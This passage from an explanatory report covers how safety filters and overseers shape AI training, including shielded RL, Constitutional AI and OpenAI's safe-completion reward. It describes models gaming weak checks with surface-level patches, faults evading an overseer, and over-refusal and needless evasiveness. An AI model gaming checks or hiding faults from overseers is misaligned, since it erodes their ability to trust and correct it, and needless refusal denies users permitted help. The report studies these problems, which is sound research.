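Once the filter was removed, agents that had trained with it but without a penalty did worse than agents trained with no protection. The penalty accounted for nearly all the safety the agents learned, while the filter mainly prevented collisions during training. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already reported a similar result for a snake game, in which agents trained without a shield outperformed shielded ones once the shield was removed.

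In a more extreme case, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that agents trained behind a filter with a standard algorithm collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed. They give two reasons. The filter hid the consequences of unsafe choices, so the algorithm overvalued them. It also kept the agents away from near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to get out of one.

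A coding assistant that has trained behind an overseer may likewise do worse without it than one that never had an overseer.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce an agent's eventual performance if the same filter stays in place afterwards. The proof assumes that the filter stops every action that would leave the safe region and changes no others. An overseer that misses some faults and breaks some sound functions does not meet this condition.

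Even without an explicit penalty, agents can also learn from a filter if its corrections interfere with their task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots playing a touchdown game that learn tactics to avoid unnecessary overrides. A coding assistant would have a similar incentive if repaired functions earned less reward than functions that were sound from the start.

### Why an edit can teach more than a rejection

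A model can learn from a rejection that something in its output was wrong, and from an edit it can also learn where the fault was and what to write instead. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents often did better with penalties proportional to the correction than with constant penalties or none. Later experiments with real drones confirmed this advantage. A constant penalty resembles a bare rejection because it is the same for small and large mistakes.

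Developers can also train the model directly on the corrected action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that pulls the agent's choices towards the filter's versions. Gadipudi and colleagues trained their agents on the actions that the filter let through or corrected. They also created artificial near-collisions to fill the gap in the data, used the filter to generate a safe action for each, and trained the agents to imitate those actions.

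With no filter running, the resulting agents had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes when they could sense only their surroundings. Agents trained by the *CBF-RL* method collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings. Agents trained by the first method but able to see the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that small imitation errors do not accumulate in a simple model of motion. Their filter caps an agent's speed toward an obstacle at α times its distance from a safety margin. If an agent starts outside the margin and never exceeds this cap by more than ν, it can cross the margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. For example, if α is 2 per second and ν is 4 cm per second, it can cross by at most 2 cm. The guarantee requires the errors to stay small wherever the agent goes, which is why the artificial near-collisions matter.

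It also matters whose actions the filter corrects. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained simulated racing cars to imitate an expert driving program that sometimes broke the track's safety limits. With a filter, the expert had no violations. The researchers then tested the trained cars without a filter.

| What the car learned from | Runs with a violation | Average lap |
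|---|---|---|
| The expert's original driving | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| The expert's driving after correction by the filter | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| The original driving, plus corrections of the car's own actions | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

Copying a flawless repaired example still produced violations, because the copy is never exact and its errors can take it past the limits. Correcting the car's own actions worked much better, but the corrections had to be current. Violations rose to 44 of 720 when the researchers calculated the corrections once per block of training steps instead of before every step. The method also needed a strong enough safety weight; at the three lowest settings, 137 of 1,080 runs had violations.

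Much of the benefit came from the data the car collected while learning. Cao and Borrelli trained new cars, without any corrections, on data from earlier runs. Cars trained on a corrected car's data had violations in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 for those trained on an uncorrected car's data.

These results suggest that a model may learn more from an overseer's edits to its own recent drafts than from a collection of finished repairs. But a racing action is a few numbers, and the filter can search for the nearest safe action. A faulty function may have several reasonable repairs, and the one closest to the original code may miss the root cause.

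### Language models trained on their own revisions

*Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) trained language models on their own repaired answers. A model responded to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then criticized each answer according to a written principle, such as avoiding harmful or illegal advice, and rewrote it. The model could repeat this with other principles. Anthropic then trained a model to produce the final revision directly from the original prompt. A later stage used reinforcement learning based on an AI's choice between pairs of answers.

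When the revision becomes the training target, the model learns to give the repaired answer straight away. However, if the model cannot recognize a fault in its own answer, the fault remains in the revision and the model trains on it. A revision that removes too much can also teach the model to be needlessly evasive.

### Safe completions instead of flat refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches a model to write an acceptable limited answer itself, so that an overseer has less to repair. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used it for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending largely on the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting fireworks material when the question was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information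 when the wording sounded more suspicious.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt and OpenAI's safety policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the model on the rest without the policy text, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. The answers take three forms: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

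The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A useful alternative can score well on helpfulness even if the model withholds what the user asked for. The invented scores below show how the formula works for a question with both harmless and harmful uses.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
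| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with details that slightly violate the policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The formula scores a limited answer higher than a flat refusal, as intended. But an answer with a slight violation can outscore a fully compliant one if the violation makes it much more helpful. The grader therefore has to penalise even minor violations heavily.

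Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain arises because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

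People who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour also favoured the new method. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

Unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safe-completion training may explain only part of this improvement. These results also come from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models.

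Other researchers have since worked on making safe answers more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to explain their reasons and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### False repairs in the training data

Training on repairs is risky if some of them only look correct. Le and colleagues warn that every false pass teaches a model to write similar surface-level patches. They argue this from how training works and did not measure the effect, since their experiments tested finished models and trained no new ones.

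The argument is plausible because a weak check, like an aliasing filter, gives good and bad outputs the same reward. Suppose a model responds to crashes by adding a guard at the crash site in 60% of attempts and by fixing the root cause in 40%. The guards stop the original crash 95% of the time, but the root-cause fixes stop it only 90% of the time because they require larger edits. If the developers train on every patch that stops the crash, 61% of the training examples will be guards. If the model reproduces the mix it trained on and the developers repeat the process, guards will make up 72% of the examples from the tenth round.

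A second check that did not guide the repairs could reverse this trend. If 30% of all guards and 85% of all root-cause fixes passed both checks, guards would make up only 35% of the training examples in the first round.

Real training data could contain many false repairs, like those in the PatchBench results. Even repairs that work can teach a narrow lesson. Dip and colleagues trained a small model to repair counts, and it often failed on new types of fault.

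False rejections can also contaminate the training data. In the patch archives described earlier, test harnesses recorded some exact copies of developers' fixes as failures, and training on those results would penalise correct work. Training on an overseer's mistaken flags would do the same. If an unnecessary repair were used as a training target, the model would learn to make unnecessary changes.

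Penalties create another risk when the overseer misses some faults. The model can avoid a penalty by writing either a sound function or a faulty one that the overseer fails to flag. The number of repairs may then fall only because the faults have become harder to detect, so developers who grade stored drafts need a check they did not use in training.
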